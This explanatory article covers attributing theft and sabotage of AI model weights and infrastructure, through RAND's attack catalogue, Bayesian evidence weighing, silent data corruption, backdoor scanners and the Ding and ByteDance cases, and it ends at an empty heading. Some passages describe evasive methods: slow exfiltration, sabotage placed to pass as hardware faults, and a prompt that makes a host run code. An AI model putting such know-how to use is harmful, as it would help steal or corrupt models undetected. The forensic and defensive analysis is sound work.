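# Identifying who steals or sabotages AI model weights and infrastructure

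## What does it mean to attribute an attack on an AI system?

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. The word also refers to the resulting statement, such as "a former employee did it" or "a foreign intelligence service did it". Police forces, security firms and governments have long attributed burglaries, bombings and computer intrusions. Attacks on AI companies now need attribution too, because these companies hold property that thieves want and depend on buildings, chips and power lines that saboteurs can reach.

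The most valuable thing to steal is the file that holds a model's weights. A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model. The file is large but easy to move. The weights of Kimi K3, which its developer lets anyone download, take up 1.5 terabytes, according to the newsletter issue *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in about three hours and twenty minutes.

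A stolen copy of a model is valuable because models cost a lot to train and little to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those models are now old, but the gap remains. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose owner keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief can also use the copy without the owner's supervision, because the owner can't refuse requests or cut off access, and the thief can remove the safeguards.

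Stealing weights means copying them, so the owner still has the original and no service goes down. An owner who doesn't notice the copying as it happens may never learn of it. Sabotage makes something stop working or work wrongly. Its target can be the weights themselves or the AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, networks, software and power supply that companies use to train and run models. Operators notice within seconds when a data centre goes offline, but they might need months to notice that somebody has altered a model to give bad answers in a few rare cases.

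### Ways in

An attack can come through an insider, cyber or physical channel. An insider misuses authorised access, as when an engineer copies the weights to a private storage account. A cyber attacker works over a network, for instance by logging in from another country with a password tricked out of an employee. A physical attacker goes through the site or its supply lines, for instance by cutting the power line that feeds a data centre.

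RAND covered theft in much more detail. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, searched for real cases, and listed 38 attack vectors (distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights) in nine categories. They found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. The categories group attacks by technique rather than route, so some cover more than one channel.

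| Category in RAND's catalogue | Vectors | One example | Usual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the owner has not updated | Cyber |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password | Cyber |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden back door in a login product | Cyber |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy | Cyber or insider |
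| AI-specific methods | 5 | A prompt that makes the host machine run code | Cyber |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A wiretap | Cyber or physical |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in | Physical |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A vendor with access to information | Any |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Insider |

The last row understates the insider problem. RAND's experts thought insider threats were part of many categories, and they agreed more about how serious those threats are as the interviews went on. They agreed much less about how feasible physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and recruited spies are, which is a problem because network records help least with those routes. The catalogue includes distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to copy its abilities without copying its weights. It leaves out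 sabotage entirely, including the severed power line.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. The lowest class is amateurs, and the second is professional criminals who choose easy targets. The third includes crime syndicates, hackers, terrorists, and insiders such as disgruntled employees. The fourth covers the routine operations of capable state services, and the fifth covers operations to which a leading cyber power gives top priority. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

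### How far a finding reaches

An attack can be attributed at three levels. The lowest is the machine or account that the attacker used, the next is the person who acted, and the highest is the sponsor, meaning the state, company or group that ordered, paid for or directed the attack. People who argue about an attribution are often talking about different levels.

Suppose somebody copies a laboratory's newest weights to a rented server abroad at 02:40 one Sunday. The laboratory keeps logs, which are automatic, time-stamped records of what was done and by which account. The log for that night shows a shared maintenance account in use at a particular workstation on the third floor. That settles the first level of attribution but not the second, because twenty engineers know the account's password.

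Suppose investigators then establish that one of the twenty, Dana, sat at the workstation and made the copy. She admits it, and says that a consultancy paid her and that she believed it worked for a start-up. The consultancy is a shell company with no traceable owner. Investigators have now settled the second level about as well as it ever can be, but they have made no progress on the third. Dana can't help them because she was a proxy, a person who carries out an attack for a sponsor, and nobody told her who the sponsor was.

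Investigators also don't have to establish the levels in order. An intelligence service might overhear foreign ministry officials discussing the stolen file, and so learn who sponsored the theft without knowing who had been in the building.

At the first level, investigators rely mostly on logs, but a log identifies only an account, not the person using it. An intruder with enough privileges can also delete or edit logs. Investigators also use hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. With a common method, the value is 64 characters long, whether the file is a one-page letter or 1.5 terabytes of weights. If police find a file on Dana's home drive and its hash matches the one on record at the laboratory, the two files are, for all practical purposes, the same. If investigators hash a log when they first copy it, they can show a year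 later that nobody has changed the copy.

Hashes also help with sabotage. An owner who recorded a model's hash before an intrusion can check afterwards whether anyone has altered the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, addressed the question of tampering after an intruder got into part of its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. For stolen weights, a matching hash is strong evidence that a file is the owner's model, but a mismatch is hardly evidence that it isn't, because changing a single number in the weights gives the file a completely different hash.

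### Who does the attributing

Each party that investigates an attack sees a different part of it. The victim has the logs, door records and personnel files, but sees almost nothing beyond its own network. Investigators the victim hires see what it shows them, and may recognize tools or rented servers from other clients' break-ins. Police with a court order can get bank statements, phone records and a suspect's laptop, at least within their own country. Intelligence services can intercept messages and run informants, so they are the most likely to learn who sponsored the attack and the least willing to explain how they know. A government can combine all this evidence and then decide whether to say anything in public, a decision that depends as much on politics as on the facts.

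As a rough guide, a victim working alone can identify the account used in an attack, police can identify the person behind it, and it usually takes an intelligence service to identify the sponsor. This is a particular problem for AI companies that suspect a state, because on their own they can generally trace the attack only to an account. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence.

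### Weighing the evidence

None of these parties deals in certainty, so it helps to have a way of saying how much a piece of evidence is worth. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when stated in odds. Odds are a probability written as a ratio: if Dana is one of twenty equally likely suspects, the odds that she did it are 1 to 19. The rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

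The prior odds that the suspect carried out the attack are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect did it than if someone else did.

Before Dana confessed, the evidence against her included a door record from the Sunday night, showing that her badge opened the building at 02:10. If she was the thief, the probability of such a record is high, say 95%. If one of the others was, it is say 5%, since she sometimes works at night. The likelihood ratio is 95 / 5 = 19, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1/19 gives posterior odds of 1, or one to one. The record sounds damning, but it leaves only an even chance that Dana was the thief because there were nineteen other people to begin with.

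Then investigators find that an untraceable company paid her $80,000 the following week. If the chance of such a payment is 20% when she is the thief and 0.2% when she isn't, the likelihood ratio is 100, and the odds that she is the thief rise to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

Somebody may also have framed Dana. Evidence planted to make another party look responsible is called a false flag, and the possibility of one raises the second number in the ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if someone else did it. If a careful thief among the other nineteen would have had a 10% chance of arranging that payment, the ratio for the same payment falls from 100 to 2, and the probability that Dana did it falls from 99% to 67%. Two pieces of evidence can also have a single cause. A colleague who borrowed Dana's badge may well have borrowed her laptop too, and multiplying both ratios as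 if they were independent would count the same borrowing twice.

Investigators seldom have measured values to put into the formula, so the decimals in its result deserve little weight. The formula is useful because people who apply it have to consider the second number, how probable the evidence would be if someone else did it, which they tend to forget.

RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack vectors to be probably out of reach for the lower three classes of attacker but feasible for the fourth or fifth. Traces of one of those eight are therefore much more probable if a state was behind the theft. Traces of a crude method are much weaker evidence against state involvement, because a state service can also trick an employee out of a password and has every reason to do so where that works.

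### The public record

Bengio and colleagues state that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights. However, RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The lack of a public report of theft is more reassuring for some kinds of thief than for others. Suppose we start with a 20% suspicion that someone has stolen a given company's weights. If the thief would have been an amateur who posts the file online, the public would probably have heard, say nine times in ten. The lack of a report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and the suspicion drops from 20% to about 2%. If the thief would have been a state service, and the public hears of one such theft in ten, the ratio is 0.9 and the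 suspicion drops only to about 18%.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but expert testimony suggests something similar. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. This claim deserves some caution, because outsiders cannot check it and only six of the 32 interviewees were national security officials. Still, RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A company that does discover a theft may hesitate to announce it because of how investors and customers might react. Laboratories may also be poorly placed to notice a theft. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels, which correspond to the five classes of attacker.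 That was a personal guess with no public data behind it, but if it is right, most of these laboratories would not keep out a capable state.

One case since then comes close to filling the gap. Fireworks AI, a US company whose machines other firms use to train and run models, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. Its first notice reported access to some secret keys and no sign that model data had leaked. It published an update on 9 November, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers among the data the intruders reached. It is unclear whether the first notice missed this. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* links the unfinished models to the first intrusion. 杨 describes the first as an intrusion into stored keys and the second, on 24 October, as the one that exposed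 customer data more widely. If so, the notice was correct when the company wrote it. Either way, this is confirmed unauthorised access to weights, but not confirmed theft of a finished frontier model. The intruders may not have been after the weights, since 杨 describes them as a gang that steals access to AI models to resell it.

The attribution here also reaches only the lower levels. The lowest level was clear early because the intruders had used Fireworks' own internal credentials in the first attack. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, but does not name it. UNN, citing Bloomberg, reports that nobody has yet identified who was behind the second attack. Customers whose unfinished models were on those machines had to learn all of this from Fireworks,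 because the logs did not belong to them.

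## How can investigators tell an attack from an accident?

An attacker clearly caused the trouble at Fireworks AI, but when investigators suspect sabotage, they often have to work out whether there was an attacker at all. Sabotage can crash a training run or make a finished model worse than expected, but worn-out chips and honest programming mistakes cause the same symptoms every day. Investigators of damaged sea cables face the same problem, because ships' anchors sometimes cut cables by accident. In the likelihood ratio for such cases, the main alternative to a suspect's guilt is that the damage was accidental.

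### How often training runs fail

Companies train large models on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each GPU does its share of a training step and then waits for the others, so a single failed GPU can stop the whole job. The operator then has to restart it from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them for maintenance and configuration changes. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

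Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs and estimates that a job on 100,000 would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. That looks high, because the paper also gives a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which would be about 29 a day on 100,000 GPUs at eight GPUs per server. But Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour, so the higher estimate is plausible.

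No operator can treat each of these failures as a possible crime. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the other failures. A crash caused by a saboteur would probably have led to the same automatic restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes whole groups of suspect machines without first looking for the exact cause, because thousands of GPUs would sit idle during the search. This is sensible engineering, but it means the operator may never learn why a run stopped.

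### One extra crash a day

Suppose a saboteur on a cluster like Meta's causes one extra crash a day. Would the total give them away? The Llama 3 figures work out at about 7.8 unexpected failures a day, or 233 in 30 days. If failures strike independently and at a steady rate, the monthly total follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a month's total strays from the average, is the square root of the average:

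√233 ≈ 15

The saboteur adds 30 crashes, about two standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a month that bad about one time in forty. A total of 263 is about six times more probable with the saboteur than without, so an operator that initially put the probability of sabotage at 1% should now put it at about 6%, which might justify a closer look but hardly an accusation.

Even this is too generous, because real failures cluster. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, about five each. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that three machines in a cluster of 63 accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. (Operators sometimes exclude a machine as a precaution, so these aren't all confirmed defects.) If every fault on Meta's cluster caused five crashes before somebody removed the machine,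 the standard deviation would be √(5 × 233), or about 34, and the saboteur's 30 crashes would be less than one standard deviation. Five is probably too many for most kinds of fault, since numerical errors are among the hardest to trace, but the true figure is surely above one.

The normal failure rate also changes over time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) followed two of Meta's research clusters for about a year. On one of them, the 30-day average failure rate ranged from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 machine-days. A driver bug caused one wave of failures, and a few machines with bad network links caused another. Some increases appeared only because engineers had added a new health check, which detected failures that had probably been happening all along. A company that adds monitors because it suspects sabotage can also expect to detect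 more failures, and may mistake the increase for confirmation of an attack.

### Sorting the failures

The total number of crashes is a weak test because the saboteur's 30 crashes add only about two standard deviations to the 233 ordinary ones. The test is much stronger if the operator sorts the crashes by who last changed the training code before each one. Suppose forty people can change the code. If the ordinary crashes are spread evenly, each person has about six, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the saboteur's crashes all follow the saboteur's own changes, that person has about 36, which is twelve standard deviations above the expected six.

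An investigator who checks forty people should expect one or two of them to be two standard deviations above average by luck, and checking every machine and code change as well will turn up more. An excess of twelve standard deviations is too large to put down to luck, but it may still have an innocent cause. The person with 36 crashes may make the most changes, or look after the least reliable part of the code. Patterns in time can also mislead. The speed of Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Meta attributed this to the midday heat, but an investigator might have linked it to somebody's working hours.

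Sorting failures by machine helps investigators distinguish hardware faults from human actions. A worn-out chip keeps causing failures on the same machine, whereas crashes that occur on each machine a particular account uses are hard to blame on hardware. Simultaneous failures also merit investigation because Wan and colleagues call them extremely rare in large-scale training, although a fault in a shared network switch or power supply can cause them.

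Sorting failures by whether the code changed is hard because faulty code and faulty infrastructure can produce the same symptom. In one month of ByteDance's large jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it had no right to use. Engineers traced 41 to the users' own code and 21 to the infrastructure. The timing of a crash doesn't identify its source either, because an operator who installs new code usually restarts the job, and a restart may bring in different machines. ByteDance's software starts with the explanations that are easiest to test. It tests the hardware, then restarts the job, and if the job fails again, it restores the earlier version of the code. If the job then runs, the new code was at fault.

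That finding gives an investigator a code change and the account that made it, but doesn't show whether the author meant any harm. The distinction mattered to ByteDance, which dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with its model training. To determine intent, someone has to read the change and judge whether it had any plausible purpose and whether the author tried to hide it.

### Chips that give wrong answers

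Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash, because a chip returns a wrong result without any error message and the training software uses the result as if it were right. Meta (2025), in a post on keeping its AI hardware reliable, puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, which would mean around sixteen on the Llama 3 cluster. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes such events as regular in large training runs. It cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to them during the 54 days, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

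These faults are hard to see in the loss, the number engineers watch most closely, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for this kind of fault, and trained identical models on them and on healthy machines. During initial training the loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart. The errors also came in bursts, and some faulty machines showed none in one of the tests. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also note that the corruption can be mistaken for harmless numerical noise.

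An error's lasting damage depends more on where it occurs than on how dramatic it looks at first. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated accidents by corrupting different parts of the calculation in two small models of about 130 million weights. Corrupting the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to did the most lasting damage, yet barely changed the training loss at the time. Errors elsewhere caused large jumps in the loss, but later training mostly reversed them. These results may not hold for the largest models. Still, a saboteur who understood them would know where to cause damage that might go unnoticed or be mistaken for a hardware fault.

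The best check is to repeat the calculation. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums (short values that work much like hashes) from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps. Of those repeats, 6% exposed hardware corruption, or about 15 steps in every 100,000, and the other 94% were false alarms.

Rerunning the computation also helps separate an accident from an attack. If the answer changes the second time, a faulty chip is the likely cause. If the same wrong answer comes back, the cause is more likely to be in the code or the data, where a person may have put it. Neither inference is certain. According to Meta, these chip faults depend on voltage, temperature and the data in use, so a faulty chip may work correctly during the rerun. Someone who controls the voltage could also, in principle, cause these faults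 deliberately.

When ordinary tests find nothing, ByteDance looks for the faulty machine by running a cut-down version of the job on different groupings of machines. In one example, engineers divide 24 machines into six groups of four, and one group fails. They then regroup the machines so that no two from the failing group are together, and run the job again. One of the new groups fails, and the faulty machine is the only one that was in both failing groups. The search assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent corruption, but a saboteur could tamper with several.

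### Altered weights and training data

The simplest check on finished weights is to compare their hash with one recorded when the model was known to be good, if the owner kept one. If the hashes differ, comparing the file with a known-good copy shows which numbers changed, and that can point to the cause. In one of Salpekar and colleagues' cases, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion jumped above ten million. The engineers traced them to the server that had held that part of the model and found the fault there. An attacker who wanted to hide a flaw in a working model would have no reason to make such a conspicuous change.

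A hash cannot reveal changes made to a file before the hash was computed. An intruder who can edit the stored hash can also make it match the altered file. During training, the weights change at every step, so investigators have no fixed copy to compare them with. Hashes of the training data files reveal later tampering, but not false material that was already in the files when the company collected them.

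To check for changes made during training, the owner can go back to a checkpoint and rerun part of the training with the same data and code. The two results should match exactly if the software always gives the same output for the same input. To achieve this in its tests, Meta had to switch off several features that make training faster. A mismatch suggests that the hardware was faulty or that somebody edited the weights after the checkpoint. But if a saboteur altered the data or the code, the second run will repeat the sabotage. The owner therefore has to use copies from before the suspected tampering, which requires some idea of when it happened.

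If no clean copy exists, the owner has to examine the model itself. The main worry is a backdoor (also called a trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the TrojAI programme to find backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find the trigger. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

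For language models, a scanner called BAIT had the best results. It looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model trained to give a fixed reply will tend to complete that reply once it has the first word, even without the trigger, so BAIT tries each possible first word and checks whether the model continues with unusually high confidence. On 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, it scored an average of 0.98 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The older methods scored 0.61, and random guessing would score 0.5. In one of TrojAI's own test rounds, BAIT scored a perfect 1.00.

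These numbers overstate how well the method works. BAIT's developers ran the 125-model comparison themselves, and the backdoors produced fixed replies, which BAIT is designed to find. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly insecure code produces no fixed reply for BAIT to find. TrojAI also left out models with more than about seven billion weights, whereas the Meta model with the 32 bad weights had two trillion. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge. They found that scanners often became too closely tuned to the models they were developed on, and that no method was guaranteed to remove a backdoor completely.

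Models can also contain "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a scanner can mistake that shortcut for a backdoor. False alarms like this matter most where real backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. If half the models have backdoors, as in the BAIT test, there is about a 95% chance that a flagged model has one. If one in a thousand does, the chance is under 2%. Even a correct alarm doesn't show who planted the backdoor, or whether it came in with public data.

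### Theft without symptoms

None of these checks will catch a thief who only copies the weights, because copying doesn't change them. Investigators have to look for other signs, most often in the access records. An account may have opened the weights at an odd hour, or may have had no reason to open them. As at Fireworks, such a record shows only that somebody could have copied the file. The access may also have an ordinary explanation, such as an engineer debugging or a badly configured backup.

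Unusual outbound traffic is another sign of an attack, but inside the cluster, a copy of the weights is hard to spot among routine checkpoints. Lablup recorded 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, and its cluster wrote them at an average of about 40 gigabytes per second. At that speed, writing a 1.5-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, takes less than 40 seconds. Investigators have a better chance of spotting the copy where data leaves the company's network, but a patient thief can send it slowly. At 10 megabits per second, 1% of a one-gigabit connection, the same file takes about two weeks to transfer.

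The owner may learn of the theft only when a copy of the weights appears elsewhere, perhaps as a download or inside a rival's product. Tests on the suspected copy may show where it came from. But by then the owner may have deleted the logs that would have shown who took the weights.

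## How are insiders who steal or sabotage identified?

An owner who still has the logs has a good start in identifying an insider, because each account usually belongs to one named employee. An outside intruder can work through rented servers and other people's passwords, but an employee who copies a file normally uses their own password and a company laptop. One log entry can therefore settle the first level of attribution and nearly settle the second. The remaining questions are whether the employee had permission, what they meant to do with the file, and whether somebody had asked them for it.

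The best-documented example is the US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The charges concerned design documents for Google's AI infrastructure rather than weights, but investigators would look for much the same records if an engineer took weights.

### How Google caught Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job allowed him to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines that house them and the software that assigns them work, so opening these documents gave no cause for suspicion. He copied such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

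He didn't upload the original files. He pasted their contents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors say that this helped him evade immediate detection. One likely reason is that a PDF made from pasted text is a new file, with a hash that matches nothing Google holds and a name that needn't resemble the original's. The pace was also unremarkable. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, which works out at under four documents a day. (Other counts are lower. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* mentions more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI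 Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government singled out 105 documents.)

Google had software that monitored transfers out of its network, and it logged uploads to storage services. But according to the indictment, Google first noticed a problem more than eighteen months after Ding's first upload, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account from China on 2 December 2023. Ding told Google's investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving the company. He signed a statement, dated 8 December, that he had permanently deleted every copy. He didn't mention the thousand files he had uploaded earlier, and Google left his access in place.

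He resigned on 26 December. About three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as chief executive of Zhisuan, a start-up that proposed to build software for training large models. Google then locked his laptop, searched the history of his network activity and found the year of uploads. The evidence was already in Google's records, but nobody looked for it until the news came from outside. If the logs had gone back only one year, Google would have had no record of the first seven months of the copying.

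The same review showed that Google's door records falsely indicated that Ding was at his office in the United States on 4, 6 and 8 December. Camera footage from the entrance showed another employee, whom Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies as an intern, scanning Ding's badge. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. One of the scans took place on the day Ding stated that he had deleted everything. Google's software compares where an employee badges in with where the employee's account logs in, and alerts the security team if the two conflict. A false badge scan can therefore reveal an employee's absence, but in this case the camera footage exposed the deception.

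The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and took his devices. A week later it searched the two personal accounts under a warrant and found the thousand files in the first. Together with Google's network history, this allowed investigators to trace the files from Google's network to his personal account. Ding had also admitted to the December upload, which made it hard to claim that someone else had used his accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He did so after the statement that he had no copies left, which is hard to reconcile with only wanting a record of his work.

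### Theft for a company or for a state

Prosecutors sorted the documents into seven categories of trade secret and, for each category, charged Ding with one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

Both offences require a trade secret, and US law protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it. The indictment therefore lists Google's guards, cameras, badge readers and confidentiality agreements at length. Ding was allowed to read the documents, but in those agreements he had promised to use them only for Google and not to take on competing work. His lawyers mostly did not dispute the copying. According to the Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, their defence was largely about whether the documents were trade secrets at all. Bloomberg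 Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that in closing they also argued that prosecutors had no evidence that he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for China.

The two offences differ in who was supposed to benefit. For theft, prosecutors must show, roughly, that the defendant took the secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, they must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The main items in the indictment relate to these questions as follows.

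| Date | Evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploads to a personal account | The theft itself |
| From June 2022 | Emails about a senior job at Rongshu, a Chinese start-up | Intent to benefit someone other than Google |
| 17 November 2023 | Presentation citing Chinese state policy on AI | Intent to benefit the state |
| 29 November 2023 | Zhisuan document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform | Intent to benefit Zhisuan |
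| December 2023 | Application to a state talent programme in Shanghai | Intent to benefit the state |
| 14 December 2023 | Memo on selling to government agencies and universities | Intent to benefit the state |

All the evidence about the Chinese government comes from the last months of 2023, and the uploads had stopped by May. Judge Vince Chhabria repeatedly raised this gap after the trial. In June 2026 he let the theft convictions stand, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. In August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that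 Ding meant to give its officials any secrets. At most, the judge said, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the autumn of 2023.

Ding's later application to a state talent programme is weak evidence of what he intended when he copied the files, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He would probably have applied sooner or later if he had meant from the start to serve the Chinese state. But he would have been about as likely to apply if he had copied the files to further his own career and thought of the state only when he had a company to fund, since a founder in Shanghai might well look to the state for money.

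Prosecutors responded that a jury could reasonably infer that Ding had already conceived the plan he carried out in late 2023 by May 2022. People often infer intentions from later conduct, but Ding's circumstances had changed in between. In June 2022 he was discussing a job at someone else's company, and he is unlikely to have planned to sell Zhisuan's services to state bodies before Zhisuan existed. The December 2023 download would have been a better basis for the charge, since it came after the evidence of intent. However, Courthouse News reports that Chhabria didn't think prosecutors had presented that download to the jury as a theft. Ding's own lawyer said they could have fixed this with a few sentences.

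On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, with two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he called the sentence longer than the standard range of zero to six months, which he thought did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, adds restitution of nearly $190,000. Both sides have appealed. Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored. If the department succeeds, the jury's verdict on those counts could be reinstated without a second trial.

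Even then the case would not have identified a sponsor. Before the trial, Ding argued that he couldn't be guilty of espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria replied that the statute doesn't require a government to have done so, Courthouse News reported. The charge concerns what the thief intended or knew, so prosecutors can win a conviction for economic espionage without proving that an intelligence officer directed the theft.

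The US government can also sanction companies on its own finding, without a criminal conviction. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies having invested, the Straits Times reports. The indictment describes an agreement, signed on 20 November 2023, that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. That is good evidence of a deal, but it doesn't show that any money moved, and Google locked Ding out less than six weeks later. Even if MiraclePlus did invest, that wouldn't show it had ordered the theft, which ended six months before the agreement was signed.

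### The ByteDance intern

Insider sabotage is harder to attribute to a person, as ByteDance's dispute with its former intern suggests. According to ByteDance, an intern in its commercial technology department who was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to disrupt the training of the team's research models. ByteDance dismissed him in August. When the story became public that October, rumours put the damage at 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected.

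Chinese press reports, drawing on chat group messages, gave a plausible account of the method. The intern had supposedly put harmful code into a model file that his colleagues shared. Some common model file formats can contain instructions that run as soon as somebody loads the file. If he used this method, the code ran under his colleagues' accounts, and the log of each ruined job would have listed the victim as the user who ran it. To find the culprit, investigators would have to find out who had last written to the file.

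An anonymous page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, alleged that the intern had also attended the meetings where colleagues discussed the faults, and had changed his code in response. Nobody outside the company has verified this, but any insider could do the same. Investigators may ask the saboteur for help without realizing it, and so reveal what they know, which an outsider who broke in would have to guess. An owner who suspects sabotage therefore has a reason to limit the search to a few people, although this slows it down.

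According to ByteDance, this suspect repeatedly denied the attack after his dismissal and blamed another intern. In November 2024 the company sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance's statements that autumn gave its conclusion without the records behind it, so outsiders had little to judge it by except that the company could see the logs but also had a reputation to protect.

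The best evidence of whether the accused man or a colleague caused the faults would be a record of who wrote to the shared file. Knowing whether the faults stopped when he left would help less. They should have stopped if he was responsible, but a guilty colleague who had just seen him take the blame would also have had good reason to stop.

### xAI's claim against Xuechen Li

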